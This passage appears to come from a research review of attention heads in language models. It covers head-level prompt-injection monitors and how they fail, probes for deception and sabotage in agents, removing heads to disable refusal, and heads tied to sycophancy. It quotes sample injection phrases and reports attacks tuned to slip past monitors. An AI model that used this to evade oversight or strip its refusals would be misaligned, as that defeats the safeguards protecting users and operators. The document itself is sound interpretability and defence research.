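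Previous-token attention would also fail the test that Luger's team proposed, which requires a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head. It is easy to see in a single head, which is why researchers discovered previous-token heads years ago. Luger and colleagues would also welcome an example in which several heads each have a clear function when strongly active, but their weak activity hides a further feature. Someone who looked only at each head's strongest examples would miss that feature.

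A convincing demonstration would probably show that removing the shared unit from all the heads involved eliminates the behaviour but leaves their other functions intact. Removing it from any one head should have only a partial effect. Researchers should also be able to find the same unit with a second method, or a second run of the same method, since otherwise it might be a product of one particular dictionary. Goodfire's ablation only partly meets the first condition, because the query piece it removed also serves another behaviour. The evidence would be more relevant to safety if it came from a model with many more than 67 million parameters.

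Someone can try to change a model's behaviour without settling whether this arrangement of heads counts as superposition. Either way, deleting the second layer's "previous token head" would leave other heads that still attend to recent tokens.

### Whether the case for neurons extends to heads

People first proposed learned units in large part because individual MLP neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are a good unit after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

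In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. In one famous example, a circuit in an image model seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main role when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Many apparent mixtures had grown in small, sensible steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

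Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. Although these topics are unrelated, the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

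Two papers question these claims. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed on a token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a network looks depends on the text used to study it, which is also true of heads.

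Even if the case for neurons is right, it doesn't transfer directly to heads. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, defines neurons as the hidden units of MLP layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that such a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can interpret that vector once and apply the label everywhere. A head's output, however, depends on the token it attends to, and in a model like Llama it can vary along 128 independent directions. The coordinates inside a head can't stand in for neurons either, because they lack the separate nonlinearity that each neuron has and are therefore arbitrary.

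The work on neurons weakens one argument for attention superposition, an idea that He and colleagues introduced partly by analogy with neurons. If neurons are less mixed than researchers thought, the analogy gives less reason to expect mixing in heads. The work on neurons doesn't affect the direct evidence from Goodfire's ablations.

Looking at outputs could also help with heads. Haiku's answer-selection head attends in many different contexts but always copies what it attends to, so it may have one function, like the "John" neuron. The line-width head, however, has three unrelated behaviours. To learn which case is more common, researchers would have to audit heads on ordinary text, much as they have audited neurons, but each head has up to 128 output directions to examine, while a neuron has one.

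## Reading heads to monitor a model

A monitor reads part of a model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Most research on head-level monitors concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. For instance, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords.

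### Weights, outputs and "attention probes"

A monitor can read a head's attention weights or its output. The weights show which tokens the head takes information from, which helps detect prompt injection because the attacker's text and the user's instruction occupy different positions. The output shows what the head has taken from those tokens, and a probe can be applied to it to detect a property such as whether a statement is true.

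Attention weights contain information that a simple probe on the residual stream would struggle to recover. A head can multiply a query from the final position by a key from another position, which a linear probe that reads only the final position can't do. After the head adds its output to the stream, the stream may not show which position the information came from.

An "attention probe", despite its name, doesn't read the model's heads. It is a separate classifier that reads the residual stream and has attention weights of its own. The version defined by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, first passes the residual-stream vector at each token *j* through a small network to get **y**ⱼ. The probe then computes

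score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(**q**ₕ · **y**ⱼ) (**v**ₕ · **y**ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(**q**ₕ · **y**ⱼ) ]

Here *h* indexes the probe's own heads. Training sets **q**ₕ, which determines how much each token counts, and **v**ₕ, which determines whether the token counts for or against an alarm. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a sycophancy probe of this type that reads a single layer. The probe's attention weights show which tokens influenced its output, but the model itself may have attended to other tokens.

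### How Attention Tracker works

The best-known monitor that does read the model's own heads comes from Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*. They noticed that when a model reads an injected instruction, some heads attend less to the original instruction and more to the attacker's. They called this the distraction effect. Their method finds the heads that show it most clearly:

1. Take 30 random sentences as data and pair them with an instruction to say a certain word.
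2. Make an attacked version of each by adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore the previous instruction and say something else.
3. For each head, add up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the original instruction.
4. Keep the head if (μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum.

The formula favours heads whose attention is consistent across inputs of the same kind. Suppose a head's average attention to the instruction falls from 0.60 on normal inputs to 0.20 under attack. If the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.04, the formula gives 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12 and the method keeps the head. If both are 0.06, the formula gives 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08 and the method rejects the head, although the average drop is the same.

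For a new input, the monitor averages the chosen heads' attention to the instruction and raises an alarm if this "focus score" is too low. The released code uses a ratio for each head:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

The ratio matters because many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt. A head that puts 0.90 there, 0.08 on the instruction and 0.02 on the data has a focus of 0.8, so the monitor can still detect a shift between the last two.

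Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of short prompts, and every AUROC was at least 0.97.

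In Llama 3 8B, a few selected heads together did better on one of the collections than either the whole model or the single most consistent head. Averaging all 1,024 heads gave an AUROC of 0.821, while the best 0.3%, or about three heads, gave 0.986. A stricter rule that left roughly one head gave 0.869.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

An injection can be present without affecting what the model does. The main evidence on this distinction comes from *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026), written by two employees of the security company Operant AI. They ran five detection methods on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks for each model and the same 1,000 benign inputs for both. Every prompt had the user's task first and the outside text after it.

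An AI judge read each response twice to determine whether the model had done what the attacker wanted, with a further check in doubtful cases. Qwen had done so in 800 cases and Gemma in 569. The researchers had not used these results to train any detector or choose its heads.

Attention Tracker used 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. The other four methods read the residual stream:

- PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to distinguish prompts with and without injections.
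- The exposure probe, designed by Dong and colleagues, reads the model's state just before it responds. Its training data came from AI agents that had or had not just received an injection from a tool.
- The role probe measures how much the outside text resembles a system message, which models normally treat as authoritative.
- J-Lens translates internal states into words the model might be about to produce and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud". This version also read part of the response, so it couldn't block an attack in advance.

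| AUROC | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Qwen, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.519 | 0.788 | 0.711 |

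Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors on successful attacks in both models, and PIShield was the best on failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that models easily recognize and refuse blatant injections, so a detector that measures recognition does best on attacks that fail. One failed attack on Qwen ordered it to ignore all rules and enter an "unrestricted expert mode". In a successful attack, an "internal note" in a support ticket asked for administrator addresses instead of a summary. To follow that note, the model had to use information from the outside text, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that use.

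The overall scores depend heavily on how many attacks succeed. Attention Tracker and PIShield tie on Qwen because 40% of the attacks succeeded, the share Gupta and Tembey had targeted. If fewer had succeeded, PIShield would have led. By the same arithmetic, PIShield would lead on Gemma unless about 84% of attacks succeeded. An operator who wants to detect attempted attacks should therefore prefer PIShield on Gemma, while one who mainly wants to stop successful attacks has a good reason to read heads.

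The advantage on successful attacks may not come from reading heads as such. What a detector is trained to detect may matter as much as which part of the model it reads. The exposure probe reads the residual stream, and it came within 0.08 of Attention Tracker on Qwen and 0.03 on Gemma, even though its training data had a different format.

Successful and failed attacks could also differ in length, wording or type. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that ended in an extra command to obey the injected text. A command that close to the end of the prompt might attract attention by itself. These versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen, where the gap was just as large, so they can't be the main explanation for the gap on Qwen.

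### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

If the two events are different, a monitor could have a separate classifier for each. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) calculated a slightly different version of the focus ratio for every head and trained two linear classifiers on the results. One predicts whether an input contains an injection, and the other whether the model will follow it. A penalty on the number of heads pushed most of the weights to zero.

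In Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection took about 10 heads, while predicting whether it would succeed took 100 to 300. The two classifiers' weights were nearly orthogonal, so they relied largely on different heads. In a Mistral model, the heads used for detection were mostly in early layers, and those used to predict success were mostly in middle and late layers. Across six models, the detection score had an average AUROC of 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed, compared with 0.953 for the classifier trained on success.

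These head counts depend partly on the penalty Qin and colleagues chose for each classifier. They used 1,200 for detection and 20 for predicting success, so we would expect the detection classifier to keep fewer heads. They chose these values because detection stayed perfect over a wide range of penalties, while success prediction gradually got worse as they removed heads. A penalty like this also tends to keep one head from a group that carries the same signal and drop the rest, so although the 10 heads are enough to detect these injections, many others may respond to them too.

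The injections were also easy to detect. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model in this study, compared with 0.691 and 0.636 on Gupta and Tembey's failed attacks. Ten heads might not be enough to detect subtler attacks.

Predicting which injections will succeed is useful because a monitor that blocks every injection also blocks tasks that the model would have completed correctly. In a sentiment classification task with a weak prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks, but the detection classifier blocked all 322. Using both classifiers blocked only 12.4% of the 322 and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the total.

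### When the same heads stop working

Hung and colleagues concluded that a set of heads chosen once would work on other datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks such as banking and encounter injections in the results their tools return. Attention Tracker's average AUROC fell from 0.97 on short prompts to 0.57 on AgentDojo. Choosing the heads again on AgentDojo data raised it only to 0.62.

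They then gave every head a weight based on how well it separated the two classes:

weight = (mean focus under attack − mean benign focus) / (variance under attack + benign variance)

With weights learned from AgentDojo, the average AUROC on new AgentDojo examples rose to 0.94, partly because a weighted sum can use the many heads in which the distraction effect is reversed. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when an attack was present.

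The weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned from other datasets, compared with 0.80 between two sets of weights learned from different samples of AgentDojo. A classifier trained on any of the other datasets reached at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. There were only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a monitor for agents needs to be trained on data from agents.

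Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on the residual stream. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it averaged an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for the weighted heads. This supports the idea that attention weights transfer better because they contain less information about the topic of the text. But the residual stream classifier was a weak baseline because it used only the last layer at the last token, and the layers PIShield selected in the newer models were well before the last one.

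### What deployed systems read

Companies that have built probes for their own products have mostly read the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. In their weighted error rate, a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

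Long texts were the main difficulty. An ordinary attention probe missed 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the chosen design, which takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, missed 3%. Softmax helps explain this kind of failure because it divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. If one suspicious token scores 5 and every other token scores 0, the suspicious token gets 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.016% among 900,000. The same is true of a model's own heads, which may be one reason Attention Tracker did poorly on agents' long tool results.

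At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a linear probe that reads every layer at once to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using fewer layers let more attacks through. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model for a closer check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the probe and second model together and found one serious vulnerability. This doesn't show how well the probe would do by itself.

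In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) extended this approach to deception and sabotage. They trained probes that read six layers, using about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to treat as false. To check an agent, they added a question after each step, such as whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

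On SHADE-Arena, where some agents secretly pursue a second task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions. On BashArena, a similar benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. Probes that combined information across layers and tokens had a clear advantage on one model, Kimi K3, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.89 for an average of simple linear probes. The researchers warn that false alarms could still be a problem in realistic use.

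Cunningham's probe improved as it read more layers, whereas Attention Tracker improved when Hung and colleagues cut the number of heads to about three. This is probably because Attention Tracker weights all its heads equally, so useless heads dilute the signal, while a trained probe can learn to give them little weight. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches fairly by training a good residual-stream probe and a good head-level classifier on the same data to predict whether an attack will succeed. For now, the evidence from deployed systems is much stronger for residual-stream probes, which also cover more kinds of misbehaviour.

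### Engineering limits and misleading tests

Some newer models have few heads that such a monitor can read. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only 10 of the 40 layers use full attention, so Gupta and Tembey could choose heads only from those. Other models have layers that attend only to recent tokens. Once the user's instruction is too far back, a head in such a layer can't attend to it, so its focus falls to zero with or without an attack.

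Fast attention code also poses a problem because it computes a head's output without storing the full table of weights. A monitor that needs those weights has to use slower code, known as eager attention. In Kawasaki and Lee's test with 2,048 tokens, eager attention raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a residual-stream classifier needed 2.2. The tables grow with the square of the text's length.

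Most of that memory is unnecessary. For a model with 336 heads, the tables for 2,048 tokens contain 1.4 billion numbers, but the monitor uses only the last row of each, which is fewer than 700,000 numbers in total. Special code could compute just those rows, though Kawasaki and Lee haven't built it.

The monitor also needs the exact token positions of the trusted instruction. Kawasaki and Lee found a bug in the original Attention Tracker code that misplaced the instruction's boundary for some models. Developers also have to choose heads again for each new model, as they do with retrieval heads.

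High test scores can come from shortcuts in the data. If the attacks in a dataset are longer than the benign texts, a classifier can do well by measuring length. Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which probes had learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from and did much worse on datasets left out of training. They cite another in which length, position or appearance could explain an AUROC of 0.998. Their own test used one layout for all prompts, which removes some shortcuts, but the attacks and benign texts still differed in content. A harder test would include benign documents that contain instructions, such as recipes or meeting notes with task lists.

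An operator can't tell how many alarms will be false from the AUROC alone, even if it is accurate. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million documents, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so 92% of its alarms would be false. In Cunningham's system, an alarm from the low-compute probe triggers the second model, and the final score combines the two, so the probe's alarm doesn't block an exchange by itself.

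Attackers can also adapt. Qin and colleagues let an attacker use their classifiers' scores to search for wording that would make the model obey while appearing safe. In the worst case, 24% of these attacks both succeeded and escaped detection, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The test used only 50 attacks on one model, and most attackers wouldn't have access to the scores.

### Whether a monitored head needs a single function

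These results suggest that a head can be useful for monitoring without having a single function. Attention Tracker's selection rule tests only whether a head's attention to the instruction drops consistently under attack. Predicting success worked best with 100 to 300 heads. A model is unlikely to have that many heads devoted solely to following injected instructions, so injections probably slightly change what many ordinary heads do. Averaging several heads that carry the same signal should also reduce noise.

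A head's other functions interfere with monitoring when they affect the same measurement. An attention-based monitor reduces each head to a single number, its focus on the instruction. If a head also attends to dates, a bank statement full of dates will lower that number just as an injection would. Polysemantic heads are therefore a bigger problem for monitors that read attention weights than for those that read head outputs, because a probe can often separate the functions in the outputs.

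Interference of this kind could help explain the poor results on AgentDojo, although nobody has checked what the heads were attending to there. It would also explain why learning new weights helped so much, since a classifier trained on data from agents can ignore the heads whose attention is diverted by long tool results.

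## Removing heads tied to refusal and sycophancy

If refusal depended on a few heads, anyone with access to a model's weights could easily disable that safeguard, and a developer could correct sycophancy the same way if it too depended on a few heads. The evidence suggests that a few heads can matter a great deal in some models, but which heads matter, and whether they strengthen or weaken the behavior, varies with the model and the method.

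### One head in a 2023 chat model

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim for localized refusal in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023 and trained to refuse harmful requests, normally complied with 4% of such requests across three sets. When the researchers disturbed a single head, it complied with 64%. In Vicuna, another chat model built on the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

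These figures come from choosing a head separately for each request, but one head chosen for a whole set of requests had a similar effect in the Llama model. Disturbing most of the other 1,023 heads made almost no difference. The model's scores on ordinary question-answering tests fell only slightly, so the effect didn't come from general damage to the model.

The type of intervention mattered more than the claim about a single head suggests. When the researchers chose heads for a whole set of requests, disrupting where the heads attended raised harmful compliance by 58 to 72 percentage points, while shrinking the heads' output to almost nothing raised it by at most three. The gap was smaller when they chose heads for each request. The heads chosen for the two interventions were also largely different, so this isn't a clean comparison of two treatments of the same head.

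One explanation is that a head with disturbed attention still writes to the residual stream, but with the wrong information. A head with a shrunken output writes almost nothing, and self-repair may compensate for the loss. Similarly, finches sang better after losing a brain region than while a drug was silencing it. The jump to 64% therefore shows that refusals are easily disrupted when this head's attention is disturbed, but not that the head contains the mechanism for refusing.

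In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced all the chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, which had no safety training. The combined model was nearly as safe as the original chat model, so the attention layers apparently supplied the necessary information even before safety training. A "safety head" may therefore be a general-purpose head whose output later parts of the model learned to use for refusals.

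### Why later results differ

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 supposed safety heads from each of three later models. Each model lost at most one of its 39 to 50 refusals.

The two studies used different models and chose heads differently. Srivastava and Panda selected heads by where they attended rather than by the effect of intervening on them, and a head can attend to relevant text without affecting the answer. They also removed the heads' output completely, which is close to the intervention that had so little effect in Llama 2. The two studies' findings on removing output differ much less than their headline results suggest.

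A third study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also removed the output of heads in Llama 3 8B, one of the three later models. It used a different criterion to choose the heads and removed more of them, and the model began to answer harmful requests. Since the model and the type of removal were the same, the different result is most likely due to which heads were removed and how many.

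The choice of method also affects where the safety heads seem to be. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Huang and colleagues found the most important heads in the middle and later layers, and they note that Zhou's were mainly in early layers. Both could be right if early heads supply information that later heads turn into a signal for refusal. But researchers who report a model's "safety heads" should say which test they used to find them.

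Counting harmful answers can also mislead, because a damaged model may be unable to give one. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads from a Qwen model, the share of replies saying it wasn't sure what the user meant rose from zero with 50 heads removed to 46% with 200 removed. They warn that these replies reflect confusion, not a recovery of the safeguards.

### Heads that suppress refusals

Removing heads can also make a model safer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe on the models' activations to predict whether they would refuse. In models with weak safeguards, the probe's score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. The score fell little or not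 at all in models with strong safeguards.

The researchers traced the drop to a small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, whose output lowered the refusal score. These heads resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the correct name. Removing about 3% of a model's heads cut harmful outputs to below 10% of requests. Before the removal, two of the weaker models produced harmful outputs for 19% to 38% of requests, depending on the benchmark. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 30, so the intervention is fairly small but involves far more than one head.

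Yin and colleagues acknowledge that removing a head may harm unrelated abilities, because one activation can carry information for several tasks, and that self-repair may undo part of the benefit. They also note that existing software would need changes to run the altered model. They removed no more than 3% of heads when generating text, because removing many could make the output collapse. The removal experiments measured responses to harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models also began to refuse harmless ones.

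Their preferred remedy leaves every head in place. For each training example, they calculated

misalignment = highest refusal score during reasoning − final refusal score

and trained the model on the 700 examples with the largest gaps, out of about 40,000. The results for two models were as follows:

| | Harmful outputs, 8B model | Harmful outputs, 7B model | Reasoning test, 8B model | Reasoning test, 7B model |
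|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

Training on the selected examples gave most of the safety benefit with a smaller loss of reasoning ability. Studying the heads helped explain the fault, but a probe on the residual stream was enough to choose the training data.

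### Training refusal to depend on more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads because of how developers trained the model, different training could spread it across more heads. Huang and colleagues tried this because they found that prompts which defeat a model's safeguards also weaken the signal from its most important safety heads. This correlation doesn't show that the weaker signal causes the safeguards to fail, since any prompt that disguises a harmful request should weaken signals that respond to harm.

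Their method switches heads off at random during training, so that the model can't rely on any particular few. They used 256 harmful requests along with ordinary ones and minimized

loss = 0.2 × (loss on harmful requests) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary requests)

Each head had a 50% chance of being off during the harmful requests, while all heads stayed on for the ordinary ones. The second term is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

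After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. Before the training, four automated attacks had produced harmful answers from the four models in 38% to 100% of cases. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases in three of the models and in up to 21% in the fourth, Qwen2-7B. Scores on seven general benchmarks changed by about three points or less. Llama 2 refused 81% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 79%, while the other three models refused slightly fewer than before.

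The main comparison is with the original models, so it can't separate the effect of switching off heads from that of extra training on refusals. A model trained on the same examples with every head on would be a better baseline. Still, we would expect the slower decline as heads are removed if refusal now depended on more heads. The slower decline also fits Wang and colleagues' guess that switching heads off at random during training creates backup heads.

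Whether refusal is concentrated in a few heads therefore depends partly on training, so a researcher who finds it concentrated in one model can't assume the same of another. Developers have a reason to spread refusal over many heads, since that makes it harder to remove by intervening on heads. Spreading it would also make refusal harder to explain head by head, though it should do little harm to monitoring.

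### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

When a model agrees with a user's false statement, it may have no internal signal that the statement is false, or it may have one that doesn't determine its answer. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for such a signal in twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

In the sycophancy prompts, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. Another set of prompts, about different facts, asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey calls the signal that separates false statements from true ones "lying", without implying any intent. For each task, a head's importance was

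importance = ‖W_O (r̄_wrong − r̄_right)‖

where r̄ is the head's attention-weighted average of values at the last token, averaged over the prompts of each kind. The measure is large if the head writes something different when the claim is wrong.

The overlap test compared the top K heads for the two tasks, with K equal to the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of K heads would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K was 15, and the lists shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Some of this overlap comes from heads that many kinds of task use. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, overlapped at four to seven times the chance level, while tasks that involved correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times.

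A head's output can change a lot without affecting the answer, so Pandey also ranked heads in three models by how swapping in their activations from the other kind of prompt affected the answer. The top 15 heads for each task had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in a small Qwen model, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first measure had found 21 of 32 in common. In Llama, the evidence that the two tasks depend on the same heads is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the same heads are active in both.

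Silencing all 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. That is reasonable for this model, but the result also limits the claim of a shared mechanism, because the model does the true-or-false task about as well without the heads. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect, lowering agreement by 61 percentage points. A developer who silenced these heads to reduce sycophancy would make Gemma-2-2B far more sycophantic.

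A monitor that reads attention weights would also miss the signal, because in Gemma-2-2B the top shared heads attended to the same positions whether the user was right or wrong. Only the information they moved was different. A probe trained on the residual stream to detect sycophancy could also detect false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey considers these scores too low for a deployed monitor.

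### Sufficient without being necessary

The case for removing heads is weaker in the largest models. Pandey copied the shared heads' activity from prompts with a correct claim into prompts with an incorrect one, and measured how much of the difference between the two was restored. In a separate test, Pandey replaced the heads' output with its average.

| | Difference restored by copying | Effect of averaging |
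|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.1% | −5.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | −20.1% |

The negative figures mean that averaging did not produce the expected loss. Pandey describes the heads in the 70B models as sufficient but not uniquely necessary, and suggests that other pathways compensate for them. "Sufficient" overstates the result, since copying the heads restored only 13% of the difference, though random heads restored less than 1%. Averaging could also have failed because other heads were already producing most of the behavior.

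Another test of sufficiency in the study, which switched off every head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance, has a similar problem. In Phi-4, restoring one of 1,600 heads made the model agree with 41% of false claims. The intact model agrees with only 1%, so the result reflects what the rest of the model can do with one head working rather than how the model normally answers.

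In Llama 3.3 70B, removing a single direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points, while averaging the 51 shared heads raised it by only three. At this model size, the direction is the better target for changing sycophancy.

Training can also change sycophancy while leaving the heads mostly the same. Meta's additional training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B cut agreement with false claims from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey suspects that a prompt could bring the old behaviour back. Huang's training was designed to change how many heads a behaviour depends on, whereas ordinary training may not reward such a change.

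### Compact directions and shared heads

The same heads can contribute to different behaviours by writing in different directions. Pandey tested agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the heads that mattered for facts also ranked high for opinions, but they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. The absolute cosine similarity between the fact and opinion directions was below 0.14, compared with averages of 0.43 to 0.81 between the heads' outputs for sycophancy and for lying. Knowing which heads are active therefore isn't enough to identify the kind of agreement, though a probe on their outputs might be.

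*Gotta Catch them all* provides the opposite case. The researchers placed Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and used persona prompts to produce three modes of sycophancy: warm accommodation, flattery to win approval, and avoidance of conflict. To isolate each mode, they subtracted the model's activations under a neutral persona from its activations under the sycophantic persona in the same situation. They then added each mode's eight strongest directions to runs with the neutral persona, and separately removed heads one at a time.

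| | Warm accommodation | Flattery | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the behaviour recovered by adding eight directions | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Heads selective for the mode, out of 96 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing ten top heads, as a share of the whole layer's effect | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Flattery can be represented by a single direction in the residual stream even if no single head produces it. For example, if 40 heads each add 0.025 along that direction, the total is 1. A researcher can easily read or add to this total, but removing any one head lowers it by only 2.5%.

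The result for flattery is the most reliable of the three. For the other modes, the share recovered varied so much between situations that the averages mean little. Removing the modes' strongest directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, so these directions aren't a bottleneck. The researchers removed them at one layer and only at the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from other positions.

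The 26 selective heads are weaker evidence of a dedicated mechanism than they seem. Removing any one of them disrupted warm accommodation at least one and a half times as much as the other modes, but no head showed the reverse pattern. Without that double dissociation, warm accommodation may just be easier to disrupt by removing single heads. The heads also interact. Removing one pair together did 1.74 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, while removing another pair did less than a quarter of the sum. Ranking heads by their individual effects would therefore underestimate the first pair and overestimate the second.

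*Gotta Catch them all* covers only one model, and its 96 heads come from six of the model's 42 layers, so a head specific to flattery could exist elsewhere. Its persona prompts might also have created differences that ordinary sycophancy lacks. When the researchers used the situations without the persona prompts, a probe still told the modes apart 96.7% of the time, but the directions only partly matched those from the persona prompts.

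The study also found a sharp mismatch between heads' activity and the effects of removing them. Removing the head whose attention shifted most under the sycophantic personas had almost no effect. The head with the strongest sycophancy-specific effect under removal showed nothing unusual on any of the six measures of head activity.

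## Steering and editing a model through chosen heads

Removing a head can only take away what it writes. To get new behaviour, such as a true answer where a model would normally repeat a misconception, a researcher has to add something to a head's output or change its weights. A successful edit is weak evidence that the model handles truthfulness in that head, because in a 2025 experiment, edits to randomly chosen heads worked about as well. A head could still be a convenient place to change behaviour even if it isn't where the model carries out a particular function, and several studies from 2026 provide evidence on how convenient heads are.

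### Adding a truthful direction

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the best-known method for steering through heads. They worked mainly with the 7B Llama model and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and record each head's 128 averaged values at the last token.
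2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, and rank the 1,024 heads by the probes' accuracy on held-out examples.
3. Keep the top K heads. For each one, find the direction θ from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of its activations along θ.
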